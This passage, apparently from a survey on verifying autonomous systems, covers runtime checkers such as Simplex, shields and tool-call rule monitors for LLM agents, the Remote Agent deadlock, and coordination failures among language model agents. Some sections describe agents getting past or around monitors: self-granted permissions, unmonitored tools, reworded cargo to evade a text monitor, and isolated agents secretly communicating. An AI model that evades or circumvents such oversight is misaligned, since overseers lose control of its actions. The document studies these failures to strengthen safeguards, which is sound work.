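On the retail tasks, Soteria improved on the best alternative by 15 percentage points with GPT-5.4-mini and by 44 with Claude Opus 4.6, so these results do not suggest that stronger models benefit less from structure. However, He and colleagues ran the models with low reasoning effort where that setting was available. An unguarded model with more time to reason might have completed more tasks and broken fewer rules, which would reduce Soteria's advantage.

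## A separate component that checks actions before they are carried out

Corrêa and colleagues could compare many language models as planners because a separate validator checked every model's plans. A similar check can be applied to individual actions while an agent runs. Engineers leave the complex decision-maker unverified, whether it is a neural network, a language model or a person, and put a small checker between it and the motors or tools. The checker can veto or replace any action, so engineers focus on verifying the checker.

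According to Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, the main advantage of a separate checker is that verifying it does not become harder as the decision-maker grows more complex, and does not have to be repeated when the decision-maker changes. Developers who retrain a network could therefore keep this part of their safety argument. The guarantee covers only what the checker enforces, and Hobbs and colleagues do not regard it as a substitute for some confidence in the decision-maker.

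### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008) cites a 2001 paper by Lui Sha, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, which describes a system that switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one. The first is untrusted. The second, the backup, may perform worse but keeps the system safe. A decision module, which contains a monitor and a switching rule, chooses between them in every control cycle:

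1. The main controller reads the sensors and proposes a command.
2. The monitor works out which state the system could reach if it followed that command for one cycle.
3. If the backup could still keep the system safe from that state, the decision module passes the command on. Otherwise, it sends the backup's command.

An arbiter lets the backup overrule the main controller. *Certified Control* (2021) describes the two together as a small trusted base, meaning the part that has to work for the safety argument to hold. Neither needs information about how the main controller selects its actions.

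The main controller can also be a person. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up, and performs this manoeuvre if that path comes too close to the ground. Hobbs and colleagues describe a flight in May 2016 in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn. His aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, and Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

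### Recoverable states

A monitor that waits for a violation acts too late to prevent it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything but certainly will. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states from recoverable ones. A state is admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint. It is recoverable if the backup, starting there, can keep all later states recoverable too. The car's state is admissible but not recoverable.

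For a vehicle heading towards a fixed obstacle, the backup might simply brake. At speed v and braking rate b, the vehicle needs v²/(2b) to stop, so the recoverable states are those in which the gap d satisfies

d ≥ v²/(2b).

The set of recoverable states depends on the backup as well as the vehicle. A backup that could also steer around the obstacle would make the set larger.

A system that starts in a recoverable state stays in one, whatever command the main controller proposes. If the monitor accepts the command, it has already checked that the next state is recoverable. If it rejects the command, the backup acts, and the next state is recoverable by the definition of the recoverable set.

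### When the brakes have to take over

Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s, can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and can brake at 5 m/s². The monitor checks it every 0.1 seconds. If the monitor leaves the planner in command for one more period, the worst the planner can do is accelerate as hard as possible. The vehicle then covers

10 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 1.01 metres

and reaches 10.2 m/s. From that speed, it needs 10.2²/(2 × 5) = 10.40 metres to stop. The backup must therefore take over when the gap is no more than about 11.41 metres. Braking at once would take only 10 metres, so the extra 1.41 metres allow for one more period under the planner.

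| Change to the example | Gap at which the backup takes over |
|---|---|
| None | 11.41 m |
| The sensor may overstate the gap by 0.5 m | 11.91 m |
| The monitor checks every 0.5 seconds | 17.35 m |
| The brakes manage only 3 m/s² | 18.35 m |

The gap of 11.41 metres assumes a dry road. On a wet road, a vehicle that starts braking at that distance but slows at only 3 m/s² hits the obstacle at about 5.6 m/s. The example also assumes the obstacle stays still. If the obstacle could move towards the vehicle, the engineer would have to add the distance it could cover while the vehicle was braking.

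The monitor can interfere less if it bases its check on the command the planner actually proposes. If the planner proposes holding the current speed, the vehicle will cover 1 metre in the next period and then need 10 metres to stop, so the planner can stay in command until the gap is 11 metres. Hobbs and colleagues also describe filters that replace an unsafe command with the closest safe one instead of switching to the backup. If the planner proposes an acceleration of 2 m/s² when the gap is 11.2 metres, a filter applied once per period would reduce it to about 0.97 m/s², while a plain switch would apply the brakes in full. The filter produces smoother motion, but it needs more computation and is a more complex component to verify.

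### Calculating the set or simulating the backup

Few systems have a recoverable set that can be described by a formula as simple as v²/(2b). Hobbs and colleagues explain that methods for calculating these sets in advance do not generally scale to systems with many changing quantities, and that the calculated set may be much smaller than the true one. If it is too small, the backup takes over in states where the main controller was still harmless. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that the way engineers characterise the recoverable set limits the switching rule they can derive.

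Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup while the system runs. It predicts the state after the proposed command, then simulates the backup from there. It accepts the command if the simulated run stays admissible and ends in a small set of states that engineers already know to be safe, such as a ground vehicle at rest, an aircraft flying in a circle, or a spacecraft in a safe orbit. This avoids calculating the full recoverable set, but prediction errors tend to grow with the length of the simulation.

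With this approach, even the backup may not need to be proved safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that checks the backup's proposals at run time, and proves that the combined system is safe. If the backup fails to find a new safe path, the system can follow the last one that passed the check, as Hobbs and colleagues explain for designs of this kind. In one of the paper's case studies, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks avoided collisions even though the networks occasionally produced unsafe commands.

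Engineers can also divide the work between components. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) uses assume-guarantee reasoning to derive each component's switching rule, so engineers don't have to analyse all the components as one system.

### Returning control and avoiding false alarms

The decision module also needs a rule for returning control. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the module returns control when the system is safe and stable. Returning control as soon as the switching condition no longer holds can make a vehicle jerk as control passes back and forth between the two controllers. In the braking example, one period of braking reduces the speed to 9.5 m/s and the gap to about 10.44 metres. This is more than the takeover distance at that speed, 10.37 metres, so the planner regains control after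 a tenth of a second. If it accelerates again, the brakes come back on in the next period. A latched design avoids this by leaving the backup in control until a separate condition holds. Auto GCAS, for instance, continues its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a course that avoids the ground.

People may also reject a checker that intervenes too often. A pilot interviewed during the development of Auto GCAS said a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The designers therefore ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers decided the system should intervene only when less than 1.5 seconds remained before a recovery would scrape the ground.

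Multiple backups can conflict. An aircraft may have one backup that avoids the ground and another that keeps it out of forbidden airspace, and the manoeuvre that avoids the ground may lead into that airspace. Hobbs and colleagues describe a modular design that deals with the most critical danger first. This makes each backup easier to verify but complicates verifying the rule for choosing between them, and the aircraft may still break the less critical limit.

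### Shields for learned policies

In Simplex, engineers usually supply the backup themselves. A shield is a checker that a program builds from a temporal logic specification and a simplified model of the agent's surroundings. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) applies shields to agents that learn by trial and reward. The shield can protect the agent during and after training, and its construction does not depend on how the agent learns.

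For example, a delivery robot might have to satisfy □¬empty, so that its battery never runs out. The model records its distance from the charger in steps, d, and its charge in units, b. Away from the charger, every action, including waiting, uses one or two units, depending on the floor. The program then removes unsafe states in rounds:

1. It removes every state in which the battery is empty.
2. It removes every state away from the charger with one or two units left, because any action could empty the battery.
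3. It removes the states two or more steps away with three or four units left, because even a step towards the charger could lead to a state it has already removed.

The search ends when the program has removed every state in which the robot is away from the charger and b ≤ 2d. The remaining states serve the same purpose as the recoverable set in Simplex. In each one, the shield permits only actions that cannot lead to a removed state. If the robot is one step from the charger with six units, the shield blocks a step further out, because the robot could end up two steps away with only four units.

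*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* says the method's main drawback is that it needs such a model, but argues that one is unavoidable when an action's safety depends on the surroundings. Shielding also improved the agent's learning in most of the paper's experiments.

*Follow the STARs* (2025) says a shield should interfere as little as possible, overriding the agent only if a violation would surely follow. How closely a shield meets this aim depends on the model. If the robot actually uses one unit of power per step on every floor in the building, the robot with six units could have taken the extra step and returned with three to spare. The shield blocks that step because the model allows for a floor where each step uses more power. Correcting the model would remove this false alarm, but a model that underestimates power use could let the robot run out.

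### Rules on tool calls

Developers can put the same kind of checker between a language model and its tools, usually with hand-written rules. In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), a rule has a trigger, a list of conditions and an intervention. The paper gives the example of an agent that can transfer money. The trigger is a transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the intervention asks the user to confirm. Other interventions end the task, carry out a fixed action or tell the model to reconsider.

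Wang and colleagues tested the rules on a coding agent with 750 risky instructions. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs. The rules flagged none of the 58 programs in two categories, but the researchers found that these programs did not contain the fault in question. The rules flagged 91 per cent of the remaining programs. The main gap was in programs that could leak information through side channels such as timing, where the rules flagged only 3 of 25.

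The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless, so about 17 per cent of the alerts were false alarms. In the category for unsafe loading of stored data, they judged all 24 flagged programs harmless. The instructions were all designed to be risky, so the 17 per cent figure does not measure how often the rules would interrupt ordinary programming.

Wang and colleagues did test a household robot agent on harmless tasks. Its success rate on these fell from 58.6 per cent without the rules to 54.3 per cent with them. Without the rules, the agent also completed up to 79 per cent of the hazardous tasks in a category, such as dropping fragile objects. With them, it completed none in any of the ten categories. Evaluating the rules' conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds on average, while the agents' tasks took 10 to 25 seconds. If a rule requires confirmation, the delay depends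 on how quickly the user answers.

The researchers wrote rules for the same kinds of risk that the tests contained. The results are good evidence that the mechanism can enforce a rule quickly, but weaker evidence that it would stop risks that no rule covers.

### Permitted actions that cause harm together

A rule that requires approval for every transfer above $1,000 does not stop an agent from making ten transfers of $900. Each transfer is within the limit, so the checker needs a running total to detect the problem. Dantas and colleagues consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on language model agents, but find that its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences.

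*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework designed for this problem. In one example, an agent that plans medical evacuations obtains a protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, amends the cargo list and sends the aircraft across. Each call is permissible by itself, but the free text of the amended list mentions ammunition, which an aircraft under a medical marking must not carry across the line.

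To detect the violation, a checker needs the aircraft's location, the earlier grant of the marking and the meaning of the text. The framework has a separate monitor for each of these aspects:

- The spatial monitor searches a graph of places and computer systems, so it can check both where an aircraft may fly and where a medical record may travel.
- The temporal monitor checks the order and timing of earlier events, for instance whether someone authorised the release of a record within the permitted period.
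- The text monitor looks for official markings and for words that suggest personal details or forbidden cargo.

Each monitor returns one of four verdicts: satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated or violated. The framework acts on the worst one returned. A match on suspicious words alone can produce only a verdict of "presumably violated", and the framework then either refuses the call or passes it to a person, depending on its settings. Before sending a call to the tool, the framework applies it to a copy of its records, obtains the verdicts and undoes the change. It sends the call only if the worst verdict permits it.

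Kekatos and colleagues first tried nine attacks of their own design. With only one monitor, 78 per cent of the attacks succeeded. With two, 33 to 56 per cent did, and with all three and the strict setting, none did. Rules that checked one call at a time let 67 per cent succeed and refused a third of the harmless runs. The researchers wrote those rules in the style of AgentSpec but did not test AgentSpec itself. AgentSpec's conditions can take the run so far as an input, so a developer could write rules that take earlier steps into account. The comparison therefore shows the weakness of rules that check each call in isolation.

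Nine attacks are too few to estimate a rate, so the researchers also generated 400 random variations in each of two domains. The framework missed no attack and refused no harmless run. The upper ends of the 95 per cent intervals were 1.8 and 2.0 per cent. All the variations came from seven families of attack that the researchers had designed, so these intervals do not cover new kinds of attack. The variations also exposed a fault that the hand-written tests had missed. The framework looked up the same permission under two names and refused all 33 harmless runs in which an agent first obtained permission and then opened a data channel.

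The drawbacks of enforcement became clearer when an agent could respond to refusals. A simple planner without access to the rules caused a violation in 77 per cent of 400 simulated missions. With the framework checking its calls, the planner caused none, but the share of missions in which it delivered the medical record fell from 100 to 85 per cent. No permitted destination was reachable in the missions it abandoned. After a refusal, the planner still found a permitted way to deliver the record in 80.5 per cent of cases. The framework took about 5 microseconds to check a call.

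A small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, was less efficient. With malicious instructions in its input, it caused a violation in 6 of 12 runs without the framework and in none of 12 runs with it. The framework refused an average of 2.4 calls per run with malicious instructions and 4.6 per run without them, so most of the refused calls were in runs that would probably have been harmless.

A monitor that takes earlier actions into account can refuse the last step of a harmful sequence, but it does not undo the steps before it. If it stops an aircraft from crossing the line, for example, the ammunition loaded earlier stays on board. Checking a whole plan in advance, as Soteria does, can reject such a sequence before it starts if the plan contains all the steps.

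### The four checkers compared

The table summarises the four designs. The tests used different tasks, so the figures do not rank them.

| | Simplex | Shield | AgentSpec | Multi-aspect framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Measured state and proposed command | State in a simplified model and proposed action | Proposed call or change of state, and the run so far | Proposed call, plus records of places, events and text |
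| Decision | Whether the next state is recoverable | Whether the action could lead to a removed state | Whether all of a rule's conditions hold | The worst of three monitors' verdicts |
| Intervention | The backup takes over | A permitted action replaces the proposed one | End the task, ask the user, run a fixed action or return to the model | Refuse the call or ask a person |
| Violations | None, if the assumptions hold | None, if the model is right | Hazardous household tasks fell from up to 79% to 0% | Missions with a violation fell from 77% to 0% |
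| False alarms | More with a larger safety margin | More with a more pessimistic model | 17% of flagged programs were harmless | None in the random tests, with an upper limit of 2.0% |
| Delay | Must fit within one control cycle | A lookup, if the program lists the permitted actions in advance | 1 to 3 ms, without a user's answer | About 5 microseconds |

### What a sound check depends on

A checker has to cover every action that could cause the harm it is meant to prevent. Kekatos and colleagues found three tools in their own system that could place a medical record without going through the spatial monitor, so an agent blocked from sending a record to a forbidden computer by one route could copy it there with another tool. The researchers now test every tool that can place a record by trying to put one in a forbidden location and checking that the attempt is refused. This test covers only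 the tools on the developers' list, so it cannot find channels missing from the design.

The checker must also be out of the agent's control. In the same system, the agent could call the tool that grants permission to release a record, so it authorised itself and released the record. The researchers fixed this by recording who issued each permission and ignoring those that came from the agent. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out a related weakness in the original Simplex design. Its guarantee holds only if the backup and the decision module run in every cycle, and an operating system fault can crash either. *S3A* (2012) describes a version that moves both to a separate processor, which also helps if an intruder takes over the main computer.

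The sensors have to be accurate enough for the checks that rely on them. A faulty navigation unit could lead Auto GCAS to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so separate monitors disable the system when a component it needs has failed. A checker that uses the same inputs as the decision-maker is also exposed to the same errors. If one network supplies the list of pedestrians to both a car's planner and its monitor, and the network misses someone, the monitor may approve a command that steers the car into that person.

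An agent needs a safe fallback whenever the checker refuses an action. A car can usually stop, although stopping on a motorway can be dangerous. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its fallback has to include a safe path to fly. Software agents can stop calling tools at any moment, but this may leave a task half done. For example, if an agent has cancelled a customer's flight and a rule then blocks the refund, the customer has neither the flight nor the money. A developer could require the agent to check both steps before starting either, or provide a fixed action that restores the booking.

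Finally, the specification has to describe the harm accurately. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could get past their text monitor by describing ammunition in words not on its list. Wang and colleagues had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write AgentSpec rules. For the coding agent, these rules stopped 87 per cent of the risky programs, but some covered only the sensitive files named in the examples. For the household robot, the paper reports that the rules caught 71 per cent of the risky cases, but its results table gives 96 per cent for what appears to be the same measure. One rule meant to prevent harmful pouring banned all pouring, including watering a plant.

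For a self-driving car, o1 generated a rule that stops the car suddenly whenever an obstacle is within five metres. A sudden stop may cause a rear-end collision, which a check on the distance ahead would not detect. With the brakes from the earlier example, a car travelling at 10 m/s also needs ten metres to stop, twice the distance the rule allows.

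## Combining verified components into a whole agent

The five-metre stopping rule and the car's brakes may each work as specified, and the car can still hit the obstacle because the rule assumes stronger brakes than the car has. An engineer who checks each part only against its own specification will not find this fault.

Correct components can form a faulty whole when their assumptions do not match. Timing can also cause faults, since one component can test a condition and act on the result after another has changed the condition. Components that share resources can each hold something the other needs, so that neither can continue. They can also affect each other through channels that the design does not list. For example, a planner can take so much processor time that a feedback controller misses its deadline.

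Several of these problems affected Remote Agent, the software that controlled a NASA spacecraft for a few days in 1999.

### The three parts of Remote Agent

Remote Agent flew on Deep Space 1, a probe that NASA launched in October 1998 to test new technology. Operators could give it goals instead of a timed list of commands. Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000), in *Remote Agent Experiment*, describe its three parts:

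- The planner turned goals into a schedule of tasks. To work out the probe's orbit, for example, it scheduled pictures of asteroids and the turns needed to point the camera at them.
- The executive broke each task down into commands for the flight software and managed tasks that ran at the same time. It resembles the sequencer in Gat's scheme, and its programmers used his language ESL.
- Livingstone, which diagnosed faults, compared the executive's commands with sensor reports to work out the state of the hardware. If something had failed, it suggested a repair to the executive.

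Another component carried all messages between Remote Agent and the flight software, so the team could run most tests on cheap simulators that had the same interface as the spacecraft.

### Five errors found before the flight

In April and May 1997, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center analysed the code that kept the executive's tasks from interfering with each other. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe this code in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. A task that needed the camera on, for example, had to record this in a lock table so that no other task could turn the camera off. A database recorded the spacecraft's actual state. A background program, the daemon, compared the lock table with the database whenever either changed, and interrupted tasks that relied on a condition that no longer held.

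The researchers reduced about 3,000 lines of Lisp to a 500-line model for the model checker SPIN. They kept the operations on the lock table, left out most other details and limited the number of tasks. They then checked that every task releases its locks before it ends, and that

□(property_broken → ◊tasks_informed),

which requires that whenever a locked condition fails, the tasks that depend on it eventually find out and end.

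The checks revealed five errors. One only made some code run twice, but the other four arose because tasks could interleave in ways the programmers had not foreseen. For example, the programmers had made sure that a task would release its locks even if the daemon interrupted it, but they had not protected the release itself, so an interruption during the release ended the task and left the lock in place.

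Each SPIN run took at most 20 seconds and explored up to about 200,000 states. Building the model took about 12 person-weeks, and checking it took one more week. The researchers did not prove that the model preserved every error in the program, so finding no errors in the model would have been only weak evidence that the program was correct. All the errors SPIN found were also in the Lisp code, and the programmers thought they would probably not have found them otherwise.

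### The race, step by step

One of the five errors was a race, in which the outcome depends on which of two programs runs first. The daemon could miss a broken condition if the signal arrived just before it went to sleep. The same mistake in another part of the executive later stopped Remote Agent in flight. In simplified form, the faulty code was:

```
repeat
    if count = event1.count then wait for event1
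    count = event1.count
    signal event2
```

Here event1.count is the number of times event1 has occurred, and count is the task's own record of that number. The comparison should keep the task from waiting for an event that has already happened. Call this task A. Task B signals event1 and waits for event2. They can block each other as follows:

1. Task A compares the two numbers. They are equal, so its next instruction is to wait for event1.
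2. Before A carries out that instruction, the scheduler switches to B.
3. B signals event1. The counter goes up, but A is not yet waiting, so the signal wakes nothing.
4. B waits for event2.
5. A resumes and waits for event1, which has just happened.

Each task now waits for a signal that only the other can send, so the two are deadlocked. Putting the comparison and the wait in a critical section, a stretch of code that the other task cannot interrupt, prevents this. B can then signal only before the comparison, which will use the new count, or after A has begun to wait, when the signal will wake it.

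### The deadlock in flight

Remote Agent took control of the probe at 11:04 a.m. on 17 May 1999. At about 7 a.m. the next day, operators noticed that it had not ordered the ion engine to stop as planned. The executive was blocked, although the rest of Remote Agent and the spacecraft were working normally. The operators collected what information they could and ended the experiment, and by late afternoon the team had found the missing critical section.

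Over 300 hours of system tests on the flight testbed had not revealed the error. According to Bernard and colleagues, the two tasks had gone through the same race condition thousands of times on the ground without a deadlock. Those runs are weaker evidence of reliability than their number suggests, because they were not a random sample of flight conditions. The order in which tasks run depends on the operating system and on whatever else the computer is doing.

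Model checking could have covered every possible order of the tasks, but nobody had applied it to this code. The programmers wrote the code after the 1997 analysis, which was meant to evaluate the method, not to approve the executive for flight.

The Ames researchers then tested whether they could find the error themselves. They received the source code on a Friday without being told where the fault was. One group picked out about 700 suspicious lines, and another modelled them in Java. By Sunday, a model checker had found the deadlock. This is good evidence that a model checker can quickly confirm a suspicion, but weaker evidence that the team would have found the error before the flight. They knew that the failure involved communication between two processes, and some of them recognised the pattern from 1997.

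### How far separation helped

A single command from the ground or the probe's own fault protection could disable Remote Agent completely. If Remote Agent failed to deal with a fault quickly enough, the fault protection would shut it down and take over. Bernard and colleagues concluded that, with these safeguards, Remote Agent could endanger the spacecraft only by using up shared resources, such as memory and processor time, or by sending an improper command. They tested the resource limits with a script written to exceed them. To catch improper commands, engineers reviewed records of test runs, and software checked the commands against the flight rules.

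This form of control did not depend on understanding the planner or proving the executive correct. Separation also let the Ames researchers analyse the lock table without modelling the planner, and the blocked executive did not disable the flight software. But dividing Remote Agent into three parts did not stop two tasks inside the executive from deadlocking. When the executive blocked, the spacecraft's engine kept running because the order to stop it never arrived. Nobody built an undivided version, so we cannot tell from this case whether the division made Remote Agent more reliable.

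The team prepared a correction within a day, but the project managers declined to send it to the spacecraft because it had not been tested enough. That Friday, Remote Agent ran a new six-hour scenario with the faulty code still in place and completed its remaining objectives. Such caution had become common as the flight approached. A review board had rejected 18 of 66 proposed changes, including six of the last ten, because there was no time to repeat the tests that each change would have required.

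In the Friday run, a sensor report about the engine disappeared somewhere between the flight software and Remote Agent, so Remote Agent's record of the engine's state was wrong. The error turned out to be harmless, and repeating the reports periodically would have prevented it.

Other mismatches had appeared earlier. The planner's tests assumed that a turn took at most 20 minutes, but some real turns took over an hour. The tests also varied parameters only in pairs, but one failure required particular values of three parameters: the engine's start-up time, the time until the next navigation pictures and the length of a turn. During the flight, the planner searched much longer than in rehearsal because the asteroid file on board differed from the one on the ground.

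### Circular assumptions

The basic assume-guarantee rule allows dependence in only one direction, but the executive's two tasks relied on each other. Dennis and colleagues warn that proofs with circular assumptions need rules known to be sound.

Suppose a robot's planner requests a speed r, and its controller reports the actual speed v. The planner guarantees that r ≤ 1 if v ≤ 1, and the controller guarantees that v ≤ 1 if r ≤ 1. Together, these guarantees don't ensure that the robot stays within 1 metre per second. If r and v are both 5, neither assumption is true, so neither component has broken its guarantee.

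The argument becomes sound if each guarantee reaches one step further than the assumption behind it:

- If v ≤ 1 at every step up to n, then r ≤ 1 at step n + 1.
- If r ≤ 1 at every step up to n, then v ≤ 1 at step n + 1.

If both speeds start at 0, they are within the limit at step 1, therefore at step 2, and so on. The first component to exceed the limit would break its own guarantee, because both components would have kept to the limit until then.

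This reasoning works for safety properties because any violation has a first moment, but it fails for statements about what eventually happens. In the Remote Agent deadlock, task A would have signalled if B had signalled again, and B would have signalled if A had. Both guarantees hold even if both tasks wait forever. To prove progress, the engineer needs something that breaks the circular dependency, such as a time limit after which one task continues without a signal.

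### Different methods for different parts

One verification method rarely suits every component of an agent. *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues, 2020) applies four methods to a simulation of NASA's Mars rover. The simulated rover visits waypoints in a loop, skips any with high radiation and must not open its arm or mast in strong wind.

| Part | Method | Example of a property |
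|---|---|---|
| Decision-making agent | AJPF, the model checker for BDI programs | If the agent sends the rover to waypoint A, it eventually believes that the rover is there |
| Interface between the agent and its surroundings | Dafny, the program verifier that Soteria also uses | The agent selects no action until the wheels, arm and mast are ready |
| Messages to the wheels, arm and mast | FDR4, a model checker for communicating processes | Every request eventually produces a result |
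| Readings from the surroundings | Runtime monitors | Wind and radiation readings are positive and have the classification that the Dafny model assumes |

The choice was partly forced, because AJPF can check only agent programs and Cardoso and colleagues did not consider it feasible to verify the other components' C++ and Python code directly.

To show that the rover never enters waypoint B when the radiation there is high, an engineer must establish that the reading is accurate and correctly classified, that the agent responds by skipping B, and that its message reaches the wheels and they respond to it. The four methods cover different steps in this sequence, and some steps are still weakly verified. For example, one Dafny condition requires the classification "Fine" whenever wind and radiation are both below 5. A program that always returned "Fine" would satisfy this condition, so she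 also needs a condition for high readings. The Dafny model also contains its own version of the agent's choices, and she would have to show that this version matches the real agent program.

Cardoso and colleagues leave the formal connection between their results to future work. A newer robot architecture, *Safe-ROS* (2025), also combines AJPF with Dafny, in this case to verify a component responsible for safety.

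### Joining the separate results

*Verifying autonomous systems* describes two attempts to make that connection. One concerns the vehicle convoy, in which each vehicle has a BDI agent. The researchers checked an agent's program with AJPF, using simplified models of the vehicles and the messages between them. They checked timing with the model checker UPPAAL, modelling the vehicles and messages in detail and simplifying the agents. They then proved a theorem for combining the two kinds of result into a statement about the full system.

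AJPF established that a vehicle that never believes it has the leader's confirmation never starts to join the convoy. UPPAAL established that if a vehicle receives the leader's agreement, the vehicle in front has made room. Together, these results suggest that no vehicle joins before there is space, assuming that a vehicle believes it has confirmation only when the leader has sent it. The simplified agents omit handling for some unexpected events, including unrequested agreements, so the UPPAAL result may not cover the cases in which a vehicle is most likely to believe wrongly that it has confirmation.

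For a search and rescue rover, the researchers instead wrote every module's contract in the same logic. A contract lists the module's inputs, the variables it can change, its assumption and its guarantee. If a module receives an input while its assumption holds, it eventually produces an output that satisfies its guarantee, without changing any variable outside its list. The researchers used these contracts to show, for the whole rover, that if every available plan needs more power than the battery has, the rover eventually plans a route to the charger unless no such route exists.

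The rule about unchanged variables is safe if modules run one at a time. But if the battery runs down while the route planner is working, a fact that was true when the planner started may be false when it finishes. The Remote Agent race condition also arose from a change between a test and the action that relied on it.

The contracts are also more general than some of the evidence for them. The contract for the module that chooses goals covers all positions, but AJPF checked the module only for particular ones. The printed formula for the final property also probably contains a misprint. The explanation of the property has "no route", but the formula has the condition that some plan exists, which makes it true of almost any run. An engineer who checked the printed version would therefore learn very little.

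### Monitoring the assumptions

A proof about the whole agent still depends on assumptions about its surroundings, and monitors can check some of these assumptions while the agent is running. For the Mars rover, Cardoso and colleagues used a tool that intercepts messages between components and passes them through automatically generated monitors.

The monitor and the proof should use the same description of the agent's surroundings. In the cruise control example from *Verifying autonomous systems*, software generates both AJPF's test environment and the monitor from one formal description of the possible sequences of events, so an engineer who revises an assumption changes both. The monitor checks each event in turn and reports any that the description does not allow at that point.

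Such a monitor misses some failures. A wind sensor stuck at a reading of 3 would pass the rover's check even in a storm. A monitor that checked only the order of events would not have noticed Remote Agent's lost engine report, because a message that never arrives is not an event. To detect the loss, it would need a deadline for the next report.

### Failures between language model agents

Multi-agent language model systems often have no written contracts between the agents. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues, who classified failures in seven such frameworks on more than 200 tasks. In one breakdown, about 42 per cent of the failures came from the specification or design of the system and 37 per cent from misalignment between agents, such as conflicting assumptions or information that an agent did not pass on. These percentages do not show how often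 the systems failed. According to *ToMAS* (2026), the classification is based on 1,642 annotated runs.

Programming provides clear examples of agents whose work is correct only in isolation. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) describes two agents changing the same program. One adds a price cache that clears a stored price whenever the existing update function changes that price. The other adds a bulk update function that writes directly to the database. Each change works alone, and version control merges them without a conflict. But after a bulk update changes a price from 100 to 80, the program can still return the cached price of 100.

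To measure such failures, the researchers ran the same tests on each change alone and on the combination. In 105 of 108 runs with deliberately altered interfaces in Django, a widely used web framework, each change passed alone but the combination failed. The same happened in one of 834 runs on tasks taken from pairs of real Django changes. Human review may already have made the real changes compatible, so neither figure estimates how often the problem occurs in everyday work.

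Conflicts that version control can detect are common. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) replayed merges of 747 pairs of proposed changes and found textual conflicts in 19.8 per cent of pairs from the same kind of agent and 41.7 per cent of pairs from different kinds. Textual conflicts stop the merge, but the pricing error would not.

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent given two tasks with two agents given one each and working at the same time. In contradictory tasks, the obvious solutions clash but a joint solution exists. In complementary tasks, the two solutions must share an interface. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the final program satisfied both requests.

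| Tasks and model | One agent with both tasks | Two agents in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory, Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 16% |
| Complementary, Claude Opus 4.8 | 86% | 57% |
| Contradictory, average for open-weight models | 60% | 19% |
| Complementary, average for open-weight models | 72% | 53% |

The researchers selected pairs that require coordination, so the gap would be smaller for ordinary pairs of tasks. Lack of programming ability does not explain the gap, because the same models did much better when given both requests together. Telling each agent about the other did not help significantly, and a message channel recovered only a small part of the loss. The agents usually discussed the right subjects, but they read messages late or not at all, or agreed on a design and then did not follow it.

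Warnings about conflicting edits can also come too late to prevent them. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) tested nine scripted scenarios. One succeeded without coordination, and four succeeded when a program gave agents these warnings. When agents edited at the same time, the warning arrived after the edit. All nine succeeded when a planner scheduled the work beforehand so that conflicting edits could not happen at the same time.

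Language model agents can deadlock, as Remote Agent's tasks did. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) uses a classic problem in which five agents sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at once, none of them can eat. With the default instructions and simultaneous moves, Gemini 2.5 Flash deadlocked in 90 per cent of 30 runs, compared with 13 per cent for agents that moved at random.

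The researchers then told even-numbered agents to take the right fork first and odd-numbered agents the left. This makes some neighbours reach for the same fork first, so one of them must wait without a fork. If all five forks are taken, at most four agents hold them, so at least one agent has two and can eat. There were no deadlocks in 20 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 16 per cent. The instruction works only if the model follows it, but a scaffold could enforce the order for any model. With three rounds of messages before each move, there were also no deadlocks in 20 runs, while a single round made almost no difference.

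Avoiding deadlock does not ensure progress. *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) describes a later experiment in which the agents' score included a bonus for avoiding deadlock. Groups of five agents using Mistral-Small 24B averaged a score of 0.827 without eating any meals.

An analysis of how agents interact must also include every channel between them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate. Developers therefore need to verify isolation before they rely on it in a safety argument.

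## Records and explanations of why an agent acted

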